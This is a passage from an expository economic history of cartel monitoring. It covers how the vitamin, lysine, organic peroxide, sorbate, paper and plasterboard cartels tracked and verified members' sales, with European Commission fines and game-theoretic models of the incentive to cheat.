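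ADM told the Commission that Whitacre had exaggerated its role in the cartel to distract the FBI from his own crimes. The Commission answered that ADM had joined the cartel months before he became an informant, and that its vice-chairman, who had no connection with the FBI, was just as involved. Whitacre's motives also have little bearing on the evidence about reporting, because Wilson explained the purchases and Mimoto kept the scorecards.

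On 27 June 1995 the FBI searched ADM's offices and the American offices of Ajinomoto and Sewon. Ajinomoto's legal department in Tokyo immediately ordered staff to destroy the remaining cartel documents in Europe and Japan. These may have included some of the records that could have shown how much lysine Ajinomoto had hidden.

In the United States, ADM paid a $70 million fine for its part in the lysine cartel. Ajinomoto and Kyowa agreed to pay $10 million each, and Cheil $1.25 million. In September 1998 a Chicago jury convicted Whitacre, Wilson and ADM's former vice-chairman, Michael Andreas. In April 2000 Griffin gave their prison terms as 24 to 30 months. *The Fly On The Wall Has Been Bugged* (Hammond, 2001) gave them as 30 months to three years, after the appeals court had reviewed the case.

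The European Commission fined the five producers almost €110 million in total, which the courts later cut to €103 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Competition* (2006). The Commission raised the basic fines of ADM and Ajinomoto by half because they had led the cartel, and one of its reasons in Ajinomoto's case was that the company had run the reporting system. It took about €1.2 million off Sewon's basic fine because Sewon had stayed out of the 1995 quotas and stopped reporting its sales. Cheil got no reduction for having reported false sales figures.

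## The vitamin cartels: annual budgets and corrections during the year

The Roche division that collected sales reports for the citric acid cartel was running a much larger scheme in vitamins at the same time. Each vitamin had its own cartel, because buyers can't replace one vitamin with another, but the cartels shared methods, executives and often members. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 November 2001* (2003) covers 13 companies and 12 vitamins and related products. Roche, which had about half of the world's vitamin sales, took part in all 12 cartels, and BASF, a German chemical company, took part in ten.

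Executives from Roche, BASF and the French company Rhône-Poulenc set up the cartels for vitamins A and E at a two-day meeting in Zurich in September 1989. These two vitamins go mostly into animal feed and made up half of the vitamin market. The firms ran the cartels through an annual plan called "the budget", and they later used the same procedure for most other vitamins. The Commission thought it closely resembled how a single company manages its finances. The executives seem to have seen the likeness too, since they called the conspiracy "Vitamins Inc.", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*.

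### Drawing up the budget

The heads of vitamin marketing usually met in August, in a hotel in or near Basel. They had already telephoned their sales figures to Roche, which opened the meeting with tables on the state of the market. They agreed on a forecast of world demand for the following year and multiplied it by each firm's market share, frozen at its 1988 level, to get the firm's quota in tonnes. They then split each quota among regions and countries.

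World demand for vitamin E, for example, was about 22,000 tonnes a year, and Rhône-Poulenc had a quota of 16 percent, or 3,520 tonnes. If the firms expected demand to grow by 5 percent, Rhône-Poulenc could sell 3,696 tonnes the next year. It could not gain a larger share by exceeding its quota, because the shares were based on sales from before the cartel. Sewon's proposal for the lysine quotas lacked this safeguard.

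The marketing heads usually decided on price increases at the same meetings, often in steps of 5 percent that took effect the following April. One firm, normally Roche, announced the increase in a trade journal or to its main customers, and the others followed. If anyone asked, they could say they were only following the market leader.

### Weekly calls and quarterly corrections

The managers responsible for Europe telephoned one another every week to discuss prices, volumes and individual customers. Every month they exchanged figures for each firm's sales of vitamins A and E in each country, in tonnes. They met in the month after each quarter to compare sales since January with the budget. A firm that was ahead had to "slow down" so the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the firms that were behind, as in the citric acid and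 lysine cartels.

The national figures helped the managers see where a shortfall came from. Suppose that at the end of June Rhône-Poulenc was 40 tonnes short of its vitamin E budget, all of it in Spain, and BASF was 40 tonnes ahead there. The managers would know to discuss Spanish customers in their next call. But national figures vary more by chance than totals for larger areas, because a single contract can put a firm far off its quota in a small country. Since the firms settled yearly, many of these differences had time to cancel out.

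There were three more levels above the regional managers. Global product managers met every quarter to check sales against quotas. The marketing heads met two or three times a year, and the heads of the divisions met to settle disputes and show that they supported the agreement. This hierarchy helped the firms control their own salespeople, which the sugar refiners had also struggled to do. In 1991 Roche complained that BASF's local offices did not always follow the vitamin C price. BASF's senior managers had promised that if Roche reported such cases, they would "change the local organisation".

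### Roche as go-between

The Japanese producers generally avoided meetings with several competitors at once. Eisai, which made vitamin E, had agreed to join the "club" on condition that the members exchanged sales data. It invited the three European firms to Japan in January 1991 and met each separately for 20 minutes, then took them all to a restaurant to discuss "orderly marketing". After that it dealt only with Roche, which met the other Europeans first and Eisai a week or two later.

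Eisai gave Roche its sales by region and received only the combined total for the three European firms. Like a sugar refiner that saw only industry totals, it couldn't tell which rival was taking its customers. It also had to trust Roche to add up the figures honestly. The European firms saw one another's sales in every country but received only a European total for Eisai, so they couldn't tell how much Eisai sold in each country.

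Takeda, the largest Japanese vitamin producer, refused to attend group meetings on vitamin C until May 1993, so Roche spoke for it at the earlier ones. Roche also represented BASF in the vitamin B1 cartel, because BASF had stopped making the vitamin and resold what it bought from Roche. At a meeting in Tokyo in November 1992, Roche reported that BASF was 50 tonnes behind its quota and asked whether Takeda could help. Takeda replied that Roche was BASF's supplier and should help BASF itself. All three firms had missed their targets because of Chinese competition, so none had a surplus to compensate BASF with.

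### What the members bought from one another

The European Commission records that Roche bought vitamin E from Rhône-Poulenc as compensation in 1996, and that Roche and BASF both did so in 1997, but it gives no tonnages. These purchases compensated for a change in demand, not for cheating. Rhône-Poulenc sold vitamin E only for animal feed, and by 1994 demand for human use was growing quickly. To keep 16 percent of the whole market, it would have had to take a growing share of feed sales from the others. In August 1994 the firms agreed to limit it to 21 percent of feed sales. If this left it with less than 16 percent of the whole market, Roche and BASF would buy the difference from it.

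In a market of 22,000 tonnes, 70 percent of it feed, Rhône-Poulenc could have sold 3,234 tonnes under this limit. Roche and BASF would then have had to buy 286 tonnes from it. The arrangement insured Rhône-Poulenc against a shift in demand, so it did not need to cut its price to keep its share.

In the vitamin B2 purchase, which has the clearest figures, the members were sharing a cost. In 1993 they realised that Coors, an American producer outside the cartel, could make more B2 than they had thought. To keep Coors from exporting its surplus, Roche agreed to buy 115 tonnes from it, half of Coors's capacity. BASF agreed to buy 43 tonnes from Roche, leaving Roche with 72. The two firms therefore split the cost in proportion to their quotas, 62 to 38.

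This solved the problem only for a while. Coors later sold its plant to ADM. In 1995 Rhône-Poulenc, a member of the vitamin A and E cartels, contracted to sell ADM's vitamin B2 in Europe. ADM's share of the European market rose from 2 to 9 percent, with most of the gain coming from Roche's share.

The vitamin B5 cartel lasted eight years without a formal compensation scheme. According to Daiichi, a Japanese member, Roche complained when Daiichi exceeded its quota but in practice tolerated an excess of up to 2 percent.

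### How trade statistics exposed Takeda

Takeda's quota for vitamin B2 was 380 to 420 tonnes a year, though it had told Roche that it wanted to reach 500. In February 1994 it reported that it had sold 421 tonnes in 1993, one tonne above its maximum. In March 1995 Roche, BASF and the German company Merck confronted Takeda with a much higher estimate of its sales. Japan's export statistics showed about 500 tonnes of vitamin B2, and the three companies estimated sales within Japan at about 80 tonnes. The total of about 580 tonnes was 38 percent above Takeda's maximum.

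According to Takeda's own memo of the meeting, its representatives declined to comment on quantities. Takeda later assured Roche that it had not expanded its factory, but added that "we cannot decrease our sales volumes either". Roche told the Commission that it had already known Takeda was underreporting its sales by up to 20 percent. If so, Takeda's lie was much bigger than Cheil's in the lysine cartel. Roche also accused Takeda of misstating its vitamin C sales, but the Commission gives no figures for this.

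The check was possible because the government collected export figures for its own purposes and Takeda was the only major producer of B2 in Japan. A firm with factories in several countries, or one that used most of its output itself, would have been harder to check. Roche and BASF were partly in the second group because they used much of their feed-grade output in pre-mixes, blends of vitamins that they sold to feed makers.

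Producers could also hide a discount in a pre-mix. In 1992 Takeda accused Roche of selling folic acid on its own at the agreed 190 marks per kilogram but charging the equivalent of only 150 marks for it in pre-mixes. Takeda and the other Japanese producers didn't sell pre-mixes, so they couldn't discount the same way. That November Roche agreed to raise its pre-mix price, and the Japanese firms, which had been selling below the list price, promised to raise their own prices.

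Roche ended the vitamin B2 agreement in about the third quarter of 1995, even though the members had discovered Takeda's excess sales. The Commission mentions no compensation from Takeda, and the other members had no way to make it pay for the excess or reduce its sales.

### Why vitamin C failed and vitamins A and E lasted

The vitamin C producers used much the same system as the makers of vitamins A and E, but their cartel lasted less than five years. The table compares nine of the cartels, using market shares from the European Commission. The third column shows outsiders' average share of the world market over most or all of each cartel's life.

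| Product | Members besides Roche | Outsiders' share (percent) | End of the cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A | BASF, Rhône-Poulenc | 4 | February 1999 |
| Vitamin E | BASF, Rhône-Poulenc, Eisai | 4 | February 1999 |
| Vitamin B5 | BASF, Daiichi | 14 | February 1999 |
| Beta-carotene | BASF | 0 | December 1998 |
| Vitamin D3 | BASF, Solvay, Rhône-Poulenc | 4 | June 1998 |
| Vitamin B2 | BASF, Takeda | 12 | September 1995 |
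| Vitamin C | BASF, Takeda, Merck | 21 | August 1995 |
| Vitamin B1 | BASF, Takeda | 12 | June 1994 |
| Vitamin B6 | Takeda, Daiichi | 35 | June 1994 |

The cartels that failed generally faced more outside competition, but there were exceptions. The vitamin B5 cartel lasted with outsiders averaging 14 percent of the market, while the B1 and B2 cartels failed with outsiders averaging 12 percent. The outsiders' growth rate probably mattered more. According to Roche, Chinese producers' share of the vitamin B6 market rose from 3 percent in 1989 to about 48 percent in 1993.

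Takeda belonged to all four of the failed cartels in the table and to none of those that lasted. It was also in the folic acid cartel, which ended in June 1994. Takeda hid sales in at least one product, so its conduct could instead explain the failures. But its products were also the ones in which outsiders were expanding, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The biotin cartel, which did not include Takeda, ended in April 1994, but its members had not set up regular monitoring of sales.

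The members of the vitamin C cartel subtracted the expected sales of Chinese and East European producers from total demand. They divided the rest, which they called the "available market", by their 1990 shares: 52 percent for Roche, 30 for Takeda, 10 for Merck and 8 for BASF. If the outsiders sold more than expected, the quotas added up to more than the members could sell.

In 1992, Takeda sold 104 percent of its quota, Roche 95.6 percent, BASF 88.5 percent and Merck 85.6 percent. If the quotas matched the 1990 shares, the four firms together sold about 96.5 percent of what they had planned. Takeda was then 4 percent above its tonnage quota but nearly 8 percent above its share of the four firms' actual sales. A note on a BASF document says that Takeda had to provide compensation in 1993. Takeda argued instead that firms that missed their quotas should get smaller ones.

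In May 1993 the European members proposed cutting every quota by 5 percent. They settled on a cut of 2.5 percent for themselves and 2.2 percent for Takeda, which left Takeda with almost exactly the tonnage it had asked for. In August, with Chinese exports still rising, they asked for 5 percent again. According to BASF, they threatened to leave the agreement unless Takeda cut its sales, and Takeda gave in. That November Takeda suggested larger cuts for BASF and Merck, which were losing more business to Chinese producers. Roche replied that the two would then abandon the scheme and flood the market with low-priced vitamin C.

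The members could compare their performance using the monthly and quarterly figures, but they still had to absorb the sales lost to outsiders. Under frozen shares, every firm had to give up sales in proportion to its quota, whether or not its own customers had left. The members rejected Takeda's proposal to buy up Chinese vitamin C together. In August 1995 they had to lower their estimate of the available European market for that year from 11,078 tonnes to 9,500.

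It isn't clear exactly when or why the vitamin C cartel ended. Roche said it had announced the end in mid-1995, but Takeda's notes of a meeting in Hong Kong on 24 August show the four firms still setting quotas and minimum prices for the rest of the year. The firms also agreed on "complete security" because of the American investigation of ADM, in which Roche's US subsidiary had received a request for documents. Fear of prosecution may have helped end the cartel, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Roche and BASF kept fixing the prices of vitamins A and E.

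The vitamin A and E producers changed their methods only after they learned that the Department of Justice was investigating vitamins. They held their last three-way meeting in November 1997. Rhône-Poulenc said it formally withdrew that December, but its executives soon resumed contact. For more than a year, senior managers of the three firms exchanged monthly sales figures from their homes. They evidently found the figures harder to give up than the group meetings.

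### Measuring the incentive to cheat

*Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2021) tested whether growth in outside supply could explain why the vitamin C cartel failed and those for other vitamins did not. It used data for 1980 to 1998 from a report by B. Douglas Bernheim, an economist who worked for more than 9,100 vitamin buyers suing the producers. Most of the data came from Roche's internal records, including monthly prices and annual figures for production costs and each firm's output.

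They first estimated demand and each firm's costs from years without a cartel, assuming that each firm then chose the most profitable output given what the others produced. They concluded that a kilogram of vitamin C cost Roche's rivals about $3 to $5 more to make than it cost Roche, a big gap for a product that sold for between $9 and $18. They then calculated the price that would have maximised the cartel's profit. The actual price had reached that level by the spring of 1993, although the estimates didn't use data from the cartel years.

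For every month, they compared what a firm would earn by keeping to its quota with what it would earn by cheating. A cheat in the model enjoys higher profits for three months, until the quarterly check exposes it, and then all the firms compete for good. Igami and Sugaya assumed that the firms valued a dollar of profit a year away at 80 cents. If profits are constant, a firm should keep to the agreement when

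cartel profit ≥ 0.054 × cheating profit + 0.946 × competitive profit.

The profits from cheating carry little weight in the average because the three months end quickly. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a month in the cartel, $15 million while cheating and $9 million under competition. A firm that cheats then averages about $9.3 million a month, less than it earns by staying honest, so it doesn't cheat. Now suppose outsiders expand and the three figures fall to $7.5 million, $11 million and $7.4 million. Cheating now earns an average of about $7.6 million, slightly more than honesty, because the cartel earns the firm little more than competition would.

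Slow monitoring can have the same effect. If the other firms in the first case took a year to discover the cheating, the weights would be 0.2 and 0.8, and cheating would be worth $10.2 million a month. Fast checks therefore help a cartel survive, but they aren't enough if membership adds too little to a firm's profit.

Using the actual data, Igami and Sugaya found that by 1995, when the vitamin C cartel collapsed, cheating had probably become more profitable for its members than keeping the agreement. In vitamins A and E and beta-carotene, keeping the agreement was clearly more profitable until the prosecutions of 1999. They attribute the difference mainly to Chinese vitamin C. A government laboratory in China had developed a cheaper way to make it in the 1980s, and more than 20 firms entered the market by 1995 after the state began to encourage production and exports. The cartel set its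 1995 quotas as if outsiders would sell no more than in 1994.

Roche had the strongest incentive to keep the vitamin C agreement at the start and the weakest by 1995. Its low costs are a likely reason, since a low-cost firm has less to fear from competition and a frozen market share stops it from taking business from weaker rivals. This fits Roche's claim that it ended the agreement, but not Takeda's notes from Hong Kong.

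The predicted timing depends on the 80-cent value. With a lower value, the model predicts that the vitamin C cartel would have been unstable almost from the beginning, and a higher value could make it stable throughout. Igami and Sugaya argue that 80 cents is realistic because managers had to allow for the risk that the cartel would end for other reasons. Stronger evidence is that, with the same value, the model correctly distinguishes vitamin C from the three products whose cartels lasted.

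The study provides less evidence about whether the monitoring worked. Based on the quarterly meetings and the use of trade statistics, Igami and Sugaya assume that members learn every firm's true output after three months. But the clearest examples of such statistics in the Commission's decision concern Japanese producers of B2 and folic acid, and Takeda seems to have hidden B2 sales for longer than three months. Because the model assumes equally good monitoring for all four products, it can show that Chinese competition was enough to end the vitamin C cartel, but it can't rule out that Takeda's misreporting ended it sooner.

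### What buyers paid and what the firms were fined

In Europe, the average price of vitamin A rose from 38.80 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) per kilogram in 1990 to 54.50 in 1998, and vitamin E rose from 18.60 to 31.10. At 1990 prices, buyers would have paid about 43 million ECU less for vitamin A in 1998 and about 100 million less for vitamin E. These figures are only a rough guide to the overcharge, because prices had fallen sharply in the late 1980s and might have recovered anyway. A fire at Rhône-Poulenc's vitamin E factory in December 1990 also caused a shortage that made the first big increases easier. Roche argued that exchange rates, limited capacity and growing demand would have raised vitamin prices without a cartel. The Commission rejected this as a defence but did not estimate what prices would have been.

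For vitamin C, Igami and Sugaya compared the cartel years with what their model predicts under competition. They estimate that the cartel cost buyers worldwide $895 million between January 1991 and November 1995 and earned producers an extra $336 million. They put American buyers' share of the loss at about $265 million, while Bernheim had put the American overcharge at $190 million. They think his figure is lower partly because he counted only the largest buyers and partly because he left out the additional vitamin C that customers would have bought at a lower price. The loss from those forgone purchases is not strictly an overcharge, because customers did not pay it.

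In the United States, Roche agreed to pay a fine of $500 million and BASF $225 million, and two senior Roche executives went to prison for four and five months. In November 2001 the European Commission imposed fines of €855 million, including €462 million on Roche and €296 million on BASF. It raised both firms' basic fines because they had led the cartels, then halved the result because they had cooperated. Rhône-Poulenc, by then part of Aventis, paid no fine for vitamins A and E because it had been the first to provide decisive evidence. The Commission could not fine anyone for vitamins B1 and B6, folic acid or biotin, because those cartels had ended more than five years before it began investigating. In 2006 the EU's Court of First Instance reduced BASF's fine to €237 million and Daiichi's from €23.4 million to €18 million, which brought the total down to about €791 million.

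## Outside accountants, consultants and official statistics in other cartels

The lysine producers argued for months about an audit of their sales and never agreed on one. Three makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in the plastics and rubber industries, had a Swiss firm audit theirs, and their cartel lasted 29 years. Other cartels instead used an outsider to add up their sales, so that each member would learn the total but not what any rival had sold.

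### The contract in the safe

The peroxide producers' written agreement took effect on 1 January 1971 and bound Akzo of the Netherlands, Peroxid-Chemie of Germany, and Luperox, which later became part of the French company Atochem. Under the terms quoted in the European Commission's decision of December 2003, the firms based their quotas on their sales in 1969 and 1970, set minimum prices and agreed to exchange sales figures every quarter. A firm above its quota had to adjust its sales over the following months. A firm below its quota could sell product to the others at a price that made up for its lost profit.

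The contract described the sales figures as uncertified, but according to Akzo, the members also promised to send them to an outside firm that would check them and calculate each member's market share. The firm was Fides, a Zurich trust company. A 1975 revision of the contract gave it the job of monitoring the quotas so that the producers could meet less often. In 1993 the Fides department that did this work became a separate consultancy, AC-Treuhand, through a management buy-out, and the same people continued to serve the producers.

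AC-Treuhand collected each producer's sales in tonnes. The companies sold similar chemicals under different names, so AC-Treuhand kept a list of product codes to make the figures comparable. It worked out how far each firm was above or below its quota, and the members used the results to settle compensation. The Commission found that AC-Treuhand had real power because it had to approve the figures before the members could negotiate over them.

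AC-Treuhand also helped the members avoid leaving evidence. It printed the agreed market shares on pink or red paper to distinguish them from ordinary meeting papers. Its staff handed out these sheets at meetings and collected them afterwards, and nobody was allowed to take them out of its offices. It kept the 1971 contract in its safe. It also reimbursed the executives' travel costs so that their trips to Zurich would not appear in their companies' accounts. Akzo and Peroxid-Chemie said that AC-Treuhand advised them on how to avoid detection, but AC-Treuhand denied this.

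When members quarrelled, AC-Treuhand urged them to compromise. In 1998 Atochem wanted a larger quota, and a representative of AC-Treuhand met Akzo in the Dutch town of Amersfoort to discuss it. Akzo later gave the Commission a table of possible quotas with a column headed "Zr". Akzo said the letters stood for Zurich and that the column was AC-Treuhand's proposal. AC-Treuhand confirmed the meeting but denied proposing anything.

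### How independent the checking was

AC-Treuhand challenged the decision in court. According to the Court of First Instance's judgment in *AC-Treuhand AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2008), the company said that its sub-agent, another company, audited the producers' sales volumes for each category of product every three to six months.

AC-Treuhand insisted that the audit had nothing to do with the cartel and that the audited figures went into a lawful statistical service, which gave each producer only the size of the market and its own sales and share. Yet it admitted that until 1995 or 1996 it had calculated how far the same three clients were from their quotas. The audit therefore probably made underreporting harder, because a producer that wanted to hide sales from the cartel would have had to deceive the auditors too, or give AC-Treuhand two sets of figures.

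AC-Treuhand said that from 1993 Akzo ran a separate system in which the producers exchanged sales and prices by country and customer, by fax or in working groups. It also said that, apart from the Amersfoort meeting, its staff had attended parts of only five of the 63 meetings listed from the end of 1993. The Commission accepted that AC-Treuhand had gone to fewer meetings than Fides, but thought this was because the cartel was running more smoothly.

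Akzo and AC-Treuhand both had reasons to slant their accounts. AC-Treuhand wanted to appear to have done only secretarial work, such as booking rooms. It accused Akzo of exaggerating AC-Treuhand's role to protect its own immunity from fines, which Akzo could have lost if the Commission had decided that it led the cartel. Peroxid-Chemie supported Akzo's account on several points, but it too was asking for a lower fine. The quota papers and the contract in the safe are better evidence, and they fit Akzo's account better than AC-Treuhand's.

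The three producers paid AC-Treuhand until the cartel ended in 1999. The firm was therefore independent of any one member but depended on the cartel for its fees. It had good reason to keep every member in the agreement, which might have made it reluctant to accuse one of lying.

The cartel would have been fairly easy to hold together even without outside checks, because it had only three main members, and in 1999 they made about 88 percent of European sales. The checks may therefore not explain why it lasted so long.

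### What AC-Treuhand risked

Akzo confessed to the Commission in April 2000, a few months after the cartel ended, and Atochem followed within a month. In 2002 Peroxid-Chemie handed over the original contract, on pink paper, which had been kept secret in a safe for decades. Peroxid-Chemie had got it back from AC-Treuhand while preparing its own request for leniency.

The European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003) puts the total fines at nearly €70 million. Akzo paid nothing because it had confessed first. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand only €1,000 because it had not usually fined consultants before. It warned that others who organised or helped cartels could expect much heavier penalties.

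AC-Treuhand appealed despite the small fine. It argued that European law prohibited agreements that restrict competition but did not punish those who merely helped the parties. It had never sold peroxides, so it had no competition of its own to restrict. The Court of First Instance rejected this argument in July 2008. It held that a firm can be liable for a cartel in a market where it does not operate if it contributed to the cartel, even in a minor or passive role, and intended, at least tacitly, to support the cartel's aims. A firm has that intent if it knew what the members were doing, or could reasonably have foreseen it, and accepted the risk.

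Unlike an ordinary accountant, AC-Treuhand could hardly claim ignorance of the cartel, because it held the quotas as well as the sales figures. The accountants who audited the citric acid association's statistics would probably not have met the second condition, knowledge of the cartel, since nothing suggests that they knew about it.

AC-Treuhand had also worked for producers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, AC-Treuhand's services included auditing reported figures. The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand again in 2009, and the EU's highest court confirmed in 2015 that such a consultancy can be liable. The Commission's *Cartels cases statistics* record a fine of €6.45 million for the broker ICAP, for facilitating several cartels in yen interest rate derivatives.

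European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) suggests that a cartel would hire an outside supervisor because a member that polices the others may later count as a ringleader and lose its chance of immunity. Ajinomoto, for example, paid a higher fine in the lysine case partly because it ran the reporting system. But this can't be why the peroxide producers turned to Fides in the 1970s, long before the Commission's 1996 leniency notice. They probably chose Fides because, from the start, it offered a neutral office in Switzerland that could do the calculations and keep the papers.

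### Sorbates: a check that worked in one direction

The makers of sorbates, which are food preservatives, had an outside check without hiring anyone. The European Commission's *Décision de la Commission relative à une procédure d'application de l'article 81* (2003) describes a cartel between Hoechst of Germany and four Japanese producers, Daicel, Chisso, Ueno and Nippon, from the late 1970s to 1996. Every spring Hoechst and the Japanese group divided expected European sales between them, and the Japanese producers then divided their share among themselves. Daicel collected the other Japanese firms' sales figures by telephone.

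Nobody verified the figures, which the members knew were often too low. Around 1992 the group noticed that Japan's export statistics showed more sorbates leaving the country than the four producers had reported. The members called the difference "grey quantities".

Hoechst could see the Japanese statistics because it belonged to an unrelated export cartel in Japan, and it repeatedly accused the Japanese producers of underreporting at meetings. The Japanese producers couldn't check Hoechst's own figures because they couldn't obtain the official German statistics.

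The export total also couldn't show which of the four was lying. In the vitamin B2 cartel, similar statistics had exposed Takeda because it was the only major Japanese producer. Here, the four replied that the official statistics were wrong or that they couldn't find the cause of the difference.

In September 1994 Hoechst suggested that a neutral Swiss organisation collect the Japanese producers' figures and report only their total. Each Japanese firm could then have given its true sales without revealing them to Daicel or Hoechst. The plan did not provide for anyone to check Hoechst. Daicel supported the idea, but some of the other Japanese producers refused. Chisso, supported by Ueno, wanted to abolish the quotas because they kept producers from selling more. In 1981 Daicel had made Chisso buy 60 to 70 tonnes as a penalty for exceeding its quota the year before, and the Japanese producers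 had then dropped such penalties at Chisso's request.

Hoechst couldn't identify the cheat, so it demanded that the whole group compensate it by adding 600 tonnes to its quota. The Japanese offered to have one of them buy product from Hoechst instead, but the amount was too large, and in March 1995 they accepted the quota increase.

| European quota | 1994 (tonnes) | 1995 (tonnes) | Share in 1994 (percent) | Share in 1995 (percent) |
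|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoechst | 2,705 | 3,109 | 53 | 56 |
| Four Japanese producers | 2,399 | 2,491 | 47 | 44 |

Hoechst gained less than it had asked for. Its quota rose by 404 tonnes, mostly because the total quota increased. At its old share it would have had about 2,968 tonnes in 1995, so the larger share added only about 140 tonnes. The Japanese producers divided their part in much the same proportions as before, so any that had reported honestly lost share along with those that hadn't.

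The problem then seems to have got worse. In September 1995 the members discussed a gap of 2,000 tonnes between the official statistics and the reported sales. The gap was equal to about 80% of the Japanese group's European quota of 2,491 tonnes, though some of the missing sorbates may have gone to other regions.

The Commission concluded that the producers had generally kept to their quotas, but it based this on sales figures from Chisso. If those figures came from the cartel's own reports, they would also leave out the grey quantities. The conclusion is therefore doubtful for the 1990s.

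Nippon left the cartel in late 1995, after appointing a new president. Nippon and Chisso then stopped reporting their sales to Daicel, so the members could no longer monitor the quotas, and the joint meetings ended in November 1996. The export statistics had shown for about four years that somebody was lying, but the members could not use them to stop it.

### An audit by a competitor

Harrington's survey mentions a cartel member, Sarrió, that let another firm come to its premises to audit its sales. Sarrió made paper, though Harrington lists the case under plasterboard. The account of the audit comes from the European Commission's 2001 decision on carbonless paper, which is used for forms that make their own copies.

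On 6 December 1994 the paper producers met to discuss the French market and disagreed about whether the figures they were exchanging were accurate. An employee of Arjo Wiggins Appleton (AWA), the largest producer, doubted Sarrió's reported sales and asked to inspect the information at Sarrió's premises. Sarrió agreed. This account comes from a statement by Mougeot, a small French producer in the cartel, and does not establish that Sarrió's figures were accurate.

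The auditor in this case worked for a rival, an arrangement the sugar refiners had avoided. A competitor's employee has an advantage over an accountant because he knows the trade and can tell when a record looks wrong. But he may also learn about the other firm's customers.

Sarrió may not have felt free to refuse the audit. AWA had 30 to 35 percent of the market and twice the capacity of its nearest rivals. Mougeot said AWA had threatened to push prices low enough to ruin most of the others, and had shown it could do so by crushing the Italian producer Binda. The Commission treated the audit as one of the stronger measures AWA used to make smaller firms comply. Refusing was riskier for Sarrió than for the sugar refiner Godchaux, which could withdraw its consent to an audit without much consequence.

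### Totals without names

Harrington counts plasterboard among the cartels that sought independent verification, but the audit he describes in that passage is the one at Sarrió. The plasterboard producers used an independent consultant to keep their individual figures private. Every quarter, Gyproc, Rigips, Knauf and Lafarge each gave him their sales in square metres. His office added up the figures and sent back the total, from which each producer could calculate its own market share but not the others'.

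Gyproc said that its competitors didn't always give accurate figures for Germany. By leaving out some of their sales, they made the market look smaller and the other firms' shares look larger. Suppose the producers sold 100 million square metres and Gyproc sold 10 million of them. If its rivals hid 8 million, Gyproc would think it had 10.9 percent of the market when it had only 10. Even if the consultant added up the numbers correctly, Gyproc might lose customers to secret discounts and still believe that it was keeping its share.

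The members of the cartel in isostatic graphite, a material used in making semiconductors and casting metal, added up their sales without a consultant. At a meeting about the Italian market, they passed round a calculator, each entered its own sales, and at the end they could all see the total.

On an ordinary calculator, the second person might see what the first had entered. A group can avoid this if the first person adds a secret number. Suppose firm A sold 120 tonnes. It adds 500 and passes on the calculator showing 620. Firm B adds its 80 tonnes and firm C its 60, which makes 760. A then subtracts the 500 and announces a total of 260. B now knows that the other two sold 180 tonnes between them, but not how much each sold. The method still fails if A and C share their figures, since they can work out B's entry, and it doesn't stop anyone from entering a false number.

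The makers of copper plumbing tubes changed how they tracked each other's sales several times. At first one person recorded each firm's deliveries by country in a spreadsheet. Around 1993 they began using data from their trade association, and in 1996 they exchanged some figures directly. From 1997 they reported to the World Bureau of Metal Statistics, which published only totals.

Other cartels used sales totals to check members' individual figures rather than to conceal them. The makers of zinc phosphate, a pigment that protects metal from rust, sent their monthly sales to a trade association. Once they had the total, they met and shared their individual sales to see whether each had kept to its share of the market. The citric acid producers made a similar comparison.

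From the end of 1994, the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche collected monthly sales figures from the carbonless paper producers and sent back totals that did not identify any company. These totals were not enough for the producers, who also secretly exchanged their individual market shares. Commission investigators found tables of these shares, given to one decimal place, at AWA's offices.

### How information can help a cheat

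Harrington wrote that it was unclear why some cartels kept their members' market shares private. Sugaya and Wolitzky offer an explanation in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018). Information about rivals strengthens a cartel by making cheating easier to detect and helping the cartel adjust its prices to demand, but it also helps a member choose the most profitable moment to cheat.

They begin with an example in which two sellers each take a cart to a park, loaded with either ice cream or umbrellas. Ice cream sells when it is sunny and umbrellas when it rains, and both kinds of weather are equally likely. A seller with the only suitable cart earns $100, while two sellers with the same suitable goods earn $30 each. If they don't know the weather in advance, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each earns $50 on average. A reliable forecast makes both worse off, because they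 both load whatever will sell that day and earn only $30 each.

In the model, each firm has a home market that it can supply more cheaply than its rivals can. The cartel earns the most if every firm charges the monopoly price at home and stays out of the other markets. Several real cartels tried to divide markets in a similar way. The European makers of choline chloride, an animal feed additive, agreed to leave North America, and the North American producers agreed to leave Europe.

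The main result depends on the assumptions that a firm can tell when a rival enters its home market and that it doesn't need to know about demand elsewhere to set its price at home. Under these assumptions, figures on a rival's sales in the rival's own territory don't help a firm detect entry or set its home price, but the firm can use them to judge when that territory is worth invading.

Suppose demand in a rival's home market is strong in half of all months and weak in the others, and stays the same from one month to the next 80 percent of the time. A firm that invades that market earns an extra $900,000 if demand is strong and $100,000 if it is weak. The rival notices at once and the agreement collapses, which costs the invader $600,000 in future profits.

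| What the firm knows about the rival's market | Chance of strong demand this month (percent) | Expected gain from invading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | $500,000 |
| Demand was strong last month | 80 | $740,000 |
| Demand was weak last month | 20 | $260,000 |

Without sales figures, the firm expects to gain $500,000 and lose $600,000 by entering its rival's market, so it stays in its own. With them, it can wait for a strong month and enter then, because it would gain $740,000, which is more than it would lose. The figures don't make the firm easier to catch, since the rival would notice its entry anyway. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove more generally that, under their assumptions, the more precisely firms observe one another's prices and sales, the more they must value future profits for the agreement to hold.

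A sales total can hide each member's sales from the others only if the cartel has enough members. If there are only two, each can subtract its own sales from the total to find the other's. A firm in a cartel of four learns only what the other three sold together, so it can't tell which of their markets is booming.

Earlier theorists had mostly missed this danger because they studied information that every firm can see, such as the market price in Green and Porter's model. More precise public information can't hurt a cartel in such models, because the members can agree to act as if the information were less precise, but they can't make a firm ignore what it has learned privately.

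Sugaya and Wolitzky also work through examples in which information about rivals makes cheating more tempting but also improves detection and pricing. In these cases, a cartel should share more when its members are patient and less when demand changes slowly. That fits the example above, since last month's sales would be useless to an invader if demand changed at random every month. In other work, they show that full openness is best in some standard models of competition.

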